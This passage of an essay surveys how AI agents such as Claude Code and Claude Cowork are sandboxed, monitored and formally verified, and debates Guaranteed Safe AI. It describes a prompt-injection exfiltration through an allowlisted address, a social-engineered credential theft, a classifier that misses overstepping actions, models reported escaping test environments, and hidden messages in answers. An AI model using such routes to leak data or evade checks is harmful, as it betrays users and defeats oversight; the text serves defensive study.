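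Claude Code originally asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. A sandbox that lets Claude write freely in the workspace but blocks the network by default reduced the requests by 84%. Anthropic also offers a classifier that approves or blocks actions automatically, but it misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such actions gets through is about 84%.

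Fixed limits are more dependable than monitoring when a harmful instruction looks legitimate. In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it, among other steps, to send the employee's login credentials to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so there was nothing unusual for a monitor to detect. A boundary that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the theft, even if the instruction seemed legitimate.

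But a fixed limit can work as specified and still let data out. Claude Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, and Anthropic's own service had to be one of them. Someone outside the company reported that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The filter let the files through because the address was on its list, and Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

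A proof that Claude contacted only approved addresses would have been correct but would not have protected the files. Anthropic fixed the problem with a narrower rule that requires requests to its service to carry a key issued to that particular virtual machine. Moon and Varshney's method could express this rule, because the rule depends only on the request and the state of the system, but someone first had to realize it was necessary. Anthropic now treats each approved address as permission to use every function available there.

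The established parts of these systems, such as the software that runs the virtual machines, held up well. Anthropic had built the failed filter itself, and it concludes that custom components are often the weakest. Agentic frameworks are also new, and attackers have had few years to expose their flaws, which is a good reason to verify them first.

Stricter isolation also caused practical problems. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the entire agent inside the virtual machine, so no program outside could make exceptions. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the part that talks with the user outside and ran only code inside. The virtual machine also prevented companies' own security software from seeing what Claude was doing.

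In 2026, developers disclosed that models had left test environments and reached outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had been relying largely on a single layer of defense.

### Richer policies for agents

Other researchers are extending verification to more complicated rules. *Tether* (2026) describes policies that can keep secret data from reaching an agent. A language model tries either to prove that a policy does this over runs of any length or to find a sequence of actions that defeats it. The proof checker Lean then verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the language model.

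*Soteria* (2026) covers business rules, such as when an airline may cancel a booking. Its monitor blocks any action that breaks a rule. Blocking alone doesn't help the user get the work done, so the agent also has a plan, verified in advance, that gives it another way to finish the task. However, a language model writes the first formal version of the rules from ordinary language, and a proof can't show that the translation is correct.

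Using a language model as the checker would be much weaker. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that a model that produces an unsafe plan can also justify the plan when asked to criticize it.

### Guarantees about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues seek guarantees about how an AI's actions affect the world, not just about which actions leave the interface. Dalrymple, also known as davidad, proposed an earlier version of this idea in his plan for protecting people's boundaries. As in that plan, a verifier must prove that the AI's output meets a safety specification according to a world model. The approach can be used with any kind of box or without one.

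They argue that testing alone can't give enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers with a better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide, from having no model, through simulators that nobody can interpret, to models that engineers have proved consistent with the laws of physics. A specification that holds in every possible world ranks highest, and it needs no model. Moon and Varshney's folder rule comes close to this, because whether the framework opens a file outside the folder doesn't depend on anything else in the world. However, a specification without a world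 model can describe only inputs and outputs, so it can forbid payments above $100 but not payments that would ruin somebody.

A guarantee that uses a world model can't be more reliable than that model, and small errors add up over a long plan, as small risks do over many questions in Turchin's scheme. If the model has up to a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the guarantee for a 1,000-step plan may have only about a 37% chance of holding. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include estimates of its own uncertainty.

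Harm is also hard to define, partly because it depends on circumstances, as with the order to open a valve. Designers can substitute something easier to measure, but a powerful optimizer may find plans that score well on the substitute and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a more cautious kind of specification, which requires the AI to have no incentive to influence the outside world. They cite Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles as an example, so a causal boundary could itself be a property to prove.

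Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI of human-level generality, because no machine, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They would therefore build proof checking into the physical world. Computer chips would run a program only with a proof that it met agreed rules, and drones and DNA synthesizers would operate only with similar proofs. Neural networks would help discover useful methods, but the most powerful systems in use would mostly be ordinary programs that carried their own proofs. People would keep control of the specifications.

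Their principle is true, but a proof shows only what is impossible within a formal description. Even if a program is proven never to write to a memory cell, a RowHammer attack can still flip the bits in it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware, and they endorse Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal to verify the hardware as well. Those proofs would depend on physics, and Yampolskiy quotes Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics is next revised.

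### The critics and the approved list

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but this didn't show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

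Biology is harder still. According to Dickson, precisely predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine the specific threats directly.

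Nora Ammann, another contributor to Guaranteed Safe AI, answers them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). A model need not be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, it can put a correct upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature that nobody can predict exactly. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers would check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This test is a cautious rule of the kind Pérez-Acle analyzed, because it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

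Ammann describes the aim as a "high security containment solution" and concedes that it isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots. The approach suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann also limits it to machines that can't discover new physical principles by computation alone. This partly answers Goertzel's objection by excluding the most capable machines.

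When an answer might contain a hidden message, Ammann suggests proving that it is the only correct answer. This would limit the machine to conveying one bit, as in Christiano's encrypted box. But a commenter asked how much economically valuable work consists of tasks with a provably unique answer.

Omohundro also replied to Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment under Ammann's post. The 2023 paper he co-wrote described an AI that would release only biochemical designs that were "provably safe for humans". His comment described a much simpler scheme, in which a biosafety board would list the DNA sequences it considered safe and a proof would show only that the synthesizer could make nothing else.

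Engineers could plausibly prove that only sequences approved by the board can be made, because this is a rule about an interface, like a rule that an agent may read only from one folder. They wouldn't need to simulate the human body. The proof wouldn't help if the board approved a dangerous sequence by mistake, or if two approved sequences could be combined into a dangerous one. The rule would also prevent anyone from making a useful new sequence until the board had examined it.

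Dickson expected that AI would not help much with verification until it was too late. In the PocketFlow demonstration, AI already wrote the proofs, and Dafny checked them in seconds. The failure came earlier, when a language model chose a condition that left the agent's document reads unchecked.
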